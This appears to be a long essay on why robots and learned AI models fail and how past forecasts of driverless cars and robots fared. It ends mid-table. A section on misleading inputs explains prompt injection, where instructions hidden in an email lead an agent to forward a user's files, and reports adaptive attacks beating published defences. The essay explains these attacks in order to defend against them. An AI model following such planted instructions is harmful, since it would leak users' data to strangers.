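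Videos of small humanoids can be misleading about larger ones. Doubling every dimension of a robot increases its mass eightfold, and Brooks calculates that the robot then needs at least eight times as much energy to keep its balance. If it falls, it lands with 16 times the energy, because it is eight times as heavy and falls from twice the height.

Designers can reduce the danger by making robots lighter. NEO is 168 centimetres tall but weighs only 30 kilograms, and it has a soft body. If its centre of mass is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall releases about 260 joules, roughly as much as a 13-kilogram suitcase dropping from a two-metre shelf. A 70-kilogram robot of the same height would release more than twice as much. NEO is therefore a good deal safer than Brooks's general argument suggests, but a fall with that much energy could still badly injure a toddler.

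An emergency stop can make a two-legged robot more dangerous, because the robot needs power to stay upright and could collapse onto someone nearby. When the power is cut, a robot vacuum stops and brakes hold a factory arm in place. A two-legged robot can also collapse without anyone pressing a button. In December 2025, a Tesla humanoid fell on camera after its teleoperator apparently disconnected, according to SlashGear. Engineers can program a robot to crouch before it shuts down, but that takes time, and it doesn't help if the battery or a leg motor has failed.

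Factories limit the danger by keeping people out of the robot's area. In a reply under Brooks's essay, someone apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics defends this as normal practice and describes a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure in industrial settings. Brooks is sceptical of the schedule, and says he has kept away from Agility's robot, Digit, when it is walking, since one fell when he was too close. Even if Agility succeeds, its robot will be working around trained adults who know it is there, while a home may contain a crawling baby or a grandparent who leans on the robot for support.

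Wheels would avoid most of this. A robot with a wide, heavy base stays upright when its power fails, so makers of wheeled robots can use an ordinary emergency stop. These robots can still tip over or trap someone's foot. Brooks expects many future "humanoids" to have wheels instead of feet. Wheeled robots can't climb stairs, however, so a household with two floors would have to buy two or do the upstairs chores without one.

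## Which failures of learned models have no complete fix?

A wide base can stop a robot from toppling, but the model that controls the robot may still misclassify a glass bowl as plastic. When conventional software fails, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and rewrite them. A learned model has no such lines, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted to fit examples. Developers correct a mistake by adding examples or changing the training, but they can't be sure the correction covers similar cases.

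Four kinds of failure seem to come from this way of building systems: mistakes in unfamiliar situations, mistakes that an attacker causes, confident false answers, and inconsistent answers. Developers have made all four rarer but haven't eliminated any.

### Unfamiliar situations

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. It causes errors because many rules can fit the same examples, and the one a model learns may not work elsewhere. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that models did worse on X-rays from hospitals outside their training data in three of five comparisons. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another source, and a neural network could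 tell the two sources apart almost perfectly. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising where an X-ray came from.

Even a slight shift in the data can lower a model's accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt a well-known image-recognition test, following the original method as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures. But the models that did best on the old test also tended to do best on the new one, so years of progress on the old test had been real.

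A shift can also raise the failure rate without introducing new conditions. Suppose a car fails once per million miles in ordinary conditions and once per thousand miles in unusual ones, which make up 0.1% of its driving. Each set of conditions then accounts for half of its failures. If a wet winter raises the unusual share to 0.2%, the car fails 50% more often, although its software hasn't changed.

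The best remedy is more varied training data, which leaves fewer situations unfamiliar. For example, initial training on varied video of human activity accounted for most of the improvement in how Figure's household robot performed in unfamiliar homes. But no dataset covers everything, and a car can still lack the context to recognise a closed lane. Developers can add a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands them to a person, but the monitor also has to work on inputs nobody anticipated. A strict monitor stops the system too often, while a lenient one misses some of the cases that matter. Restricting the system's operating domain is cruder but more dependable.

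### Inputs designed to mislead

An attacker can make a model fail on an ordinary input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that a model classified as a panda with 58% confidence and changed every pixel by an amount too small to see. The model then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

Their explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of 150,000 colour values by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker changes every value by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that raises the total, it rises by 150,000 × ε × the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of values, which is about 390 here. The attacker's changes are therefore several hundred times more effective than random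 noise, and a model can pass every test with noisy pictures but still fail on the attacker's picture.

Developers can train a model on such altered pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack on a standard small-image test, the best result at the time. They estimated that people would score only about 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly show the original object. Perfect accuracy on this test is therefore the wrong target, but the model still scored well below the estimate for people.

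For AI agents, the more pressing attack is prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or email the agent will read. For example, a message that an assistant is asked to summarise might contain an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately. But a language model receives both as one stream of text, and it has learned only a tendency to follow the legitimate commands and ignore instructions planted in the data.

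Defences often do worse in later tests than in the papers that introduce them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 recent defences against attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. An average failure rate is also less informative when an attacker chooses the inputs. If an attack works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

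The most promising remedy is to assume that an attacker may fool the model and to limit the damage. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model writes a plan using only the user's request. A separate model reads the untrusted text but can't use tools, and conventional software enforces rules about where information can go. The system completed 77% of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. An attacker could still corrupt a summary but couldn't add a step to the plan.

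### Confident false answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, stating falsehoods as confidently as facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Their explanation has two stages. In the first, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. To avoid false statements, it would have to distinguish them from true ones, but for some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, the data contains no pattern that would let it do so. Kalai and colleagues prove that, if there are far more possible falsehoods than truths, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the error rate it would have on a balanced true-or-false test. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only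 once, they expect a model at this stage to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Developers who compete on these tests will tend to select models that guess.

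Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to penalise errors instead of leaving the problem to separate tests for hallucination. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, the expected score is

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model with 80% confidence should decline to answer.

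In figures OpenAI published alongside the paper, its older o4-mini model got 24% of a set of short factual questions right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model was hardly trustworthy either, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

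### Are false answers inevitable?

Some theorems that seem to show that no model can avoid hallucination apply only to certain models and facts. One is in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from other facts. It also assumes that the model is calibrated, which here means that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur. Under these conditions, the model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors. The theorem doesn't apply to arithmetic or to facts that appear many times. It also doesn't apply to a model that developers have since trained to decline to answer, because that model no longer imitates the mix of statements in its original training data.

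Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They represent the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to each input, and count any other output as a hallucination. For any list of models that a computer could generate, they construct a function that differs from each model on at least one input. This shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly. But their definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, and most users aren't worried about that kind of answer.

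Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that false answers are unavoidable. A program with a database of checked answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and decline all others. It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be much use. These theorems don't settle the practical question of how many useful answers a model must give up to avoid most of the false ones.

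To decline at the right moments, a model must be able to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested this for models that read images. It gave them two example questions for each of several visual skills and asked how many of 100 similar questions they would get right. They predicted about 84% on average. Their predictions identified the harder of two skills only 52% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Other example questions raised this to between 58% and 68%, but the average scores of other models identified the harder skill 94% of the time. Developers could therefore use measured scores, rather than a model's own predictions, to decide which jobs it should decline. But these results concern whole skills, and a model may be better at judging a single answer.

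### Inconsistent answers

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Developers can turn this randomness off and, with more effort, remove the small rounding differences between runs. The model will then always give the same answer to an identically worded question, even if that answer is wrong, but a slight rewording may still change the answer.

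*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and variations. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

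Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower score is still useful because it is closer to what a company needs to know before it lets a model work alone.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries. Reading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This suggests that many errors happen when the model interprets the picture, before reasoning could catch them.

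Engineering does reduce these failures. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months. It also invites the public to submit new everyday questions that models get wrong. If newer models score much worse on these than on the existing questions, developers have mostly fixed familiar cases rather than improved reliability in general.

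Rabanser and colleagues treat an agent's consistency as separate from how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can recognise that it is likely to fail, and how severe its failures are. If an agent always mishandles scanned invoices, it fails consistently, and a company can stop giving it scanned invoices. Failures are harder to contain when the agent mishandles a random 5% of all invoices, because nobody knows which ones to check.

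### How reliability falls on longer tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of task they can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs each agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human working time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts success half the time. The agent is often several times faster than the people.

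Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. Its first results for Claude Opus 4.5, published in December 2025, showed a wider gap, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours at 50%, though Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant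 to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, since it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate it. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, which statisticians call a constant hazard. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

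S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks will complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks. Its horizon for 80% success, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, is 60 × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 19 minutes. Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) shortens the horizon about tenfold. At METR's original estimate that horizons double every seven months, adding each of those nines at the same task length would take about two years.

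Ord found that this constant-hazard curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. But in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted new estimates in which the chance of failure falls as a task continues. These use a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter k to the constant-hazard model. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is lower. The estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6.

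For an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks, the two models give quite different horizons:

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

Ord notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence what length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time.

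### Does the hazard really fall?

A hazard curve can fall even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of the tasks are hard, and an agent has a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and an 80% chance in each hour of a hard one. It completes 55% of one-hour tasks and 42.5% of two-hour tasks. The risk of failure seems to drop from 45% in the first hour to 23% in the second, although neither kind of task has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't be used to distinguish this kind of mixture from a hazard that falls during each task.

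Tasks of similar length differ greatly in how reliably a model completes them. According to METR, GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would succeed in six out of six attempts on only about one in 64 of these tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task provide a better test. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. Zhao found that the five leading models in METR's older data succeeded in both runs of the shorter task more often than this predicts, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task, perhaps because errors compound. This inference depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, such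 as that a long task is like a short one continued. In METR's newer data, the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed. Overall, the evidence only weakly suggests that the hazard rises within a task, and it doesn't show that the hazard falls.

The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. An agent can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours.

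Results from real work show the same mixture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. If those tasks are typically twice as long, a constant hazard would predict 21%. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, so differences between tasks could explain the slow decline. None of these rates is close to what unsupervised work would require. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

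### Using a model that still makes mistakes

A company can often use a model whose errors it can't eliminate. Kelly and colleagues point out that AI models have helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow, while still failing questions that people find easy. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof and rejects faulty steps, however convincing they look, so mathematicians can use a model that makes many mistakes.

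Most work has no perfect check, but an imperfect one helps. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 1% of them wrong. A check that catches 90% of errors would cut the wrong decisions from 100 to ten. If it also flags 5% of the correct decisions, staff will have 585 cases to review, which at five minutes each would take about six people a full day. A second copy of the same model makes a poor check because it will tend to misread the same requests.

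Companies can also limit what an agent may do. An agent that can read email but can't send it can't forward anyone's files, however cleverly an attacker words a message. If an agent works on a copy of a database, or its payments wait a day before they leave the account, staff have time to undo its mistakes. Whether a failure counts as contained or open therefore depends on the job:

| Failure | Contained | Open |
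|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | A warehouse robot that stops and calls a worker | A lorry that must drive on any road in any weather |
| Misleading inputs | An assistant that drafts replies for approval | An assistant that reads strangers' emails and makes payments |
| False answers | A legal search tool whose users read the cited cases | Medical advice that no doctor reviews |
| Inconsistent answers | A coding agent whose changes must pass thorough tests | An agent that decides benefit claims alone |

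Containment works badly when errors happen faster than people can respond. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The software was conventional, but a learned model connected to the same markets could do as much damage before anyone understood what was wrong. In such cases, automatic limits on spending or speed help more than a human supervisor does.

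Hidden errors are harder to limit. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. Better models may reduce hidden errors by less than their overall error rates suggest. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. The reviewers miss 20 errors. If a new model makes only eight obvious errors but still makes 20 subtle ones, its errors fall by 72%, but the number that reviewers miss falls by only 18%. Reviewers may also become less attentive as they find fewer mistakes, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

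If an action can't be undone, a company has to prevent the error beforehand or leave the decision to a person. Nobody can recall private data once a stranger has copied it, and a refund doesn't undo the harm from a wrong dose of medicine. Small permissions can also add up to a large risk. A $50 limit caps the loss from one mistaken payment, but an attacker who finds wording that fools one agent can use it the same day on every other agent running the same model.

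## What did past forecasts get right and wrong?

Most forecasts that gave a date for unsupervised machines have been too early, and the people selling the machines have usually missed by the most. Sceptics have a better record on dates, but some were also badly wrong, and others worded their forecasts in ways that made them hard to disprove.

### Driverless cars

General Motors promised self-driving cars by 1960 in its Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair. GM promised them again at the 1964 fair, and in 2010 it gave a new date of 2030, according to a list in Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) that draws on the historian Peter Norton.

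In a 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, then head of Google's driverless-car project, said it was hard to say when the cars would be ready. His elder son could get a driving licence in four and a half years, he said, and his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That October he told journalists that his goal was for the boy not to need a licence. Levin (2015), in *Google’s self-driving cars are coming sooner than you think*, reported this as a four-year horizon for a car that people could buy, which made Urmson's hope sound more like a date.

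Other forecasts were much bolder. In September 2016 John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that a "fully autonomous fleet" would provide most of its rides within five years. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, he also expected private car ownership to "all-but end" in major US cities by 2025. At the time, Lyft was still testing cars with GM in San Francisco and Phoenix (Krisher 2016, *Exec*). Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021, the deadline for his first forecast.

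Elon Musk has probably missed more deadlines than anyone. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said there would be a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. Brooks and the investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted the second forecast, and no Tesla robotaxis existed by that date.

In July 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would "probably" offer autonomous rides to about half the US population by the end of the year (Bloomberg, *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision*, 2026). He called this a goal that depended on regulators, and he also expected hundreds of thousands of robotaxis on US roads by the end of 2026 (Value the Markets, *Tesla profit plunges in latest quarter*). CleanTechnica's ironically titled *Tesla Robotaxis Now Cover 50% of the USA* (2026) puts the actual share of the population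 covered in 2025 at 0%.

Musk does little better on a more lenient count. By November 2026 Tesla was running cars without supervisors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, but those cities hold less than 3% of the US population. Its robotaxis had driven about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by October, which would average only 16 miles per car across a fleet of 200,000. *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (Kirkham and Sriram, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Musk and his executives were more guarded when analysts asked about the slow rollout.

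### What people bet on

Bets can be better evidence than speeches, because two people who disagree have to settle what would count as being right. In 2010 the journalists Tim Lee and Ryan Avent bet $500 on whether Avent's infant daughter would need to learn to drive. According to The Dish's *Learning To Drive, RIP* (2010), Avent would win if someone without a licence could get into a commercially available car in Washington on his daughter's 16th birthday in 2026, fall asleep and wake up in Philadelphia. Nobody could help to guide the car, from inside or "over the air".

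No company offered that trip in 2026, so Lee was right, but his reasons were less accurate. According to National Review, he expected juries and timid regulators to cause much of the delay. But several states allowed driverless taxis while the cars were still mishandling school buses and closed lanes, so the technology caused at least as much of the delay.

In April 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 60% chance that driverless ride-sharing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He lost about a dozen bets on self-driving cars, and in *Self-driving car bets* (2023) he judges that only Phoenix might have qualified in time. According to EVMagz (2026), Waymo reached ten US locations in early 2026, when it launched in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The Texas launches were on 24 February, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New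 York Setback* (2026). Christiano had thought seven years would probably be enough, but it took about ten.

He now thinks that 30% to 40% would have been a sensible estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. When a reader asked him for a new forecast in 2023, he gave a median of two and a half years for service in ten of the 50 largest US cities, which meant early 2026. He was off by only a few weeks if we count San Jose, which Waymo covers from its Bay Area service, instead of Orlando, which is not among the 50 largest. But he had changed his estimate within a minute of posting it, so he was probably both well calibrated and lucky.

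Many people who knew the field expected a longer wait. Christiano writes that almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high, and that the three who worked on driverless cars thought it was crazy. Levin reported in 2015 that most car executives expected a commercial autonomous car to take a decade or more. Specialists in a 2014 University of Michigan survey typically expected full automation around 2030.

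| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1939 | Self-driving cars | 1960 | Missed by decades |
| Avent, 2010 | A sleeping passenger can go from Washington to Philadelphia | 2026 | Missed |
| Michigan survey, 2014 | Full automation | About 2030 | Not due |
| Urmson, 2015 | His son won't need a licence (a goal) | Late 2019 | Missed; Waymo opened to the public around Phoenix a year later |
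| Christiano, 2016 | 60% chance of driverless taxis in ten US cities | July 2023 | Happened in February 2026 |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are driverless | September 2021 | Missed |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself across the United States | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Missed; there were none |
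| Musk, 2025 | Robotaxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, 2025 | Hundreds of thousands of robotaxis | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |

Modest forecasts did better. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?*, Urmson left Google to run the self-driving company Aurora and then predicted driverless services in "certain communities" within five years. Waymo's service around Phoenix was enough to make that prediction true.

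### Aircraft and household robots

Forecasters have been too early about other machines as well:

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| South Korean government, 2006 | A robot in every home | 2020 | Missed |
| Bill Gates, 2006 | Robots become a nearly universal part of daily life | None | Can't be scored |
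| UBS, Swiss bank, 2017 | Technology for remotely controlled airliners could appear | 2025 | Too vague to score |
| Airbus and Cathay Pacific, 2021 (a plan Reuters reported) | One pilot in the cockpit during long-haul cruise | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, early 2025 | Thousands of Optimus humanoids work in Tesla's factories | End of 2025 | Apparently missed |

Gates called his article *A Robot in Every Home*, but he gave no year. He compared robotics with the personal computer industry of 30 years earlier. If the comparison held exactly, robots would be as common in about 2036 as computers were in 2006, so it is too early to judge whether he was right. No airline carries passengers without pilots, but UBS didn't clearly predict that one would by now. It wrote that the technology "could" appear, which is compatible with almost any outcome.

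The Airbus and Cathay plan was much more precise. It depended on regulators, and EASA has since put off its decision on reduced crews until 2030. The forecast for Optimus comes from Quartz's *Even Elon Musk sounds unconvinced by Elon Musk*, which notes that Tesla's next report to shareholders didn't mention the robot. Tesla was still installing production lines for it in April 2026.

How close South Korea came to its target depends on what counts as a robot in the home. A robot vacuum presumably would, and companies have sold tens of millions of them. But if the target meant a robot that does general housework, no country has come close to meeting it.

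### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions about technology and promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen "by" a certain year, but that most would happen "no earlier than" a certain year.

Brooks also keeps a list of forecasts by industry leaders, which he copied from a website in 2017. By January 2026, the deadlines for 18 of the 20 had passed, and Brooks found that none had come true, even late. His 2022 review counted 23 forecasts rather than 20, but had the same result. The list is good evidence that these executives were overconfident, though the failures are more like a few large mistakes than 18 separate ones because the companies all needed similar technology to work.

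The hardest of Brooks's own predictions to score is that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. Waymo opened a service roughly like this in San Francisco in 2024. If "driverless" means that nobody is on board to drive, Brooks was wrong by about eight years. He expected a wait of at least 14 years, and it took less than seven. That is a proportionally larger error than Christiano's, which was in the other direction.

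The prediction still stands if "driverless" means that the car gets no human help, because Waymo's cars request advice from remote workers. Brooks prefers this definition. He wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's service "looks and feels" like the one he predicted for 2032 or later, but wasn't what everyone had been expecting. He has since scored such cases as "hemming and hawing", a category for achievements that resemble what he said would take longer but don't match what companies had promised.

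Brooks has some grounds for this. He recalls that in 2018 a self-driving car meant one that operated without help from anyone at a company office. Waymo's pick-up and drop-off points aren't fully arbitrary either, since the app chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him at his door. But he originally commented that Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis could already provide the service he was predicting. He was comparing the service passengers get, and most passengers get much the same service from Waymo.

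Brooks has also changed definitions between predictions. He predicted that driverless taxis wouldn't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. In 2026 Brooks decided to let services with remote helpers count, since Waymo would still have to go from ten cities to 50 in a single year. Under that more relaxed rule, his prediction for 2032 is wrong. The strict rule, in turn, makes it harder for executives to get any credit for forecasts that came true late. A fair score would apply one rule to everybody:

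| Brooks's prediction | No earlier than | If nobody is on board | If nobody helps at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Doubtful, since Waymo opened in Phoenix's suburbs in 2020 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Right | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
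| Arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in one US city | 2032 | Wrong | Right so far |

The argument over one prediction makes his record look worse than it is. He predicted that between 2023 and 2027 a new approach would succeed deep learning as the "next big thing" in AI. Large language models fit those dates, though they are a form of deep learning, and he admits he had no idea what the new thing would be. He was too optimistic about some other changes. For example, he predicted that cities would reserve districts for driverless cars by 2031, and he now considers that prediction in grave danger.

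Brooks predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home would appear as a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he wrote that there had been no such demonstration, and that the "homes" in humanoid videos were film sets with wide walkways. Figure's test that year took place in 30 unfamiliar homes rather than on film sets, but it covered only three chores and didn't test whether a robot could cope with stairs.

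### When sceptics were wrong

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to computerize. They argued that a driver takes in so much information that it is hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules behind the decision. Within six years Google was testing cars on Californian streets, and Waymo's taxis now make such turns routinely. Levy and Murnane were largely right about the rules, since engineers had to rely on models that learn from examples, but they mistook the limits of programming with explicit rules for the limits of computers in general.

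Sceptics have also claimed vindication too soon. In January 2024, three months after Cruise stopped its driverless service, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described doubters as "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The column didn't claim that robotaxis had failed for good, but it generalised from one company's failure to the whole industry. Waymo's cars were still operating, and the company opened its San Francisco service to everyone later that year.

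The same column quoted a warning from Brooks that another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and investment in AI, might be just around the corner. None has come in the nearly three years since. Two years before that warning, Brooks had listed the technology behind large language models as a possible next big thing but called it "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine", and ChatGPT was released that November.

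Brooks may have underestimated Tesla as well. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that it might never manage one. In September, Tesla added purpose-built cars without steering wheels to its Austin service. The fleet is too small to show that the service will succeed, so Brooks could say that this deployment isn't "realistic", but that word makes his forecast difficult to check.

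### Why so many dates were too early

Forecasters often take a demonstration as a sign that a product is close. In his 2015 talk, Urmson showed recordings in which Google's car recognised a school bus and found its way through roadworks. He also said it should understand a police officer's hand signals. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo recalled its cars for mishandling all three. The early demonstrations were real, but they couldn't show how often the cars would fail.

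Urmson told the same audience that people make a mistake that leads to a crash about once in 100,000 miles, while a self-driving car makes about 1,000 decisions per mile. To match people, the car can therefore make only one such mistake in about 100 million decisions. He still hoped to finish in four and a half years. Knowing how reliable a system must be is evidently not enough to predict how long the work will take.

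A reader of Christiano's account suggested another reason. People can often see that a technology is about to overcome what they think is the main obstacle, but then they find many smaller ones. Even someone who knows about these can underestimate their combined effect, since a delay in overcoming any one of them can delay the whole service.

Commercial incentives favour early dates. Founders may struggle to raise money if they give a date 15 years away, and they can announce a new date if they miss a five-year deadline. Zimmer was competing with Tesla for customers and investors when he published his forecasts. In the same essay, he argued that a driverless future would come through fleets such as Lyft's, and that Musk's plan for owners to rent out their own cars would be hard to scale. Sceptics can have commercial interests too. Brooks co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots,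 so he gains if buyers doubt humanoids.

Past optimism is easy to exaggerate. Christiano thinks the evidence for wild optimism consists mainly of company valuations, vague headlines and Musk. Brooks's list shows that the optimism extended beyond these, but both accounts can be right if executives announced early dates while many of their engineers expected later ones. People also repeat Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis far more often than the accurate forecasts. Waymo promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and did, then promised five more cities for 2026 and had launched in all five by the end of February. Those forecasts were easier because Waymo controlled the launch dates, which were only a few months away, but leaving them out makes the industry's record look worse than it was.

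"No earlier than" predictions have the opposite bias. They can be right because the technology is hard, because nobody has tried to build it or because a company ran out of money. Brooks predicted that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021 and that no profitable garage would let cars park themselves before 2023. Both predictions were correct, but Brooks noticed that nobody was working on either idea and asked whether he deserved any credit.

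If someone had predicted every January from 1939 to 2020 that no driverless taxi service would open to the public in the next five years, they would have been right 77 times out of 82, or 94% of the time. The five mistakes, from 2016 to 2020, would have come when a better forecast was most useful.

### Forecasts that are not due yet

| Forecaster | Claim | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
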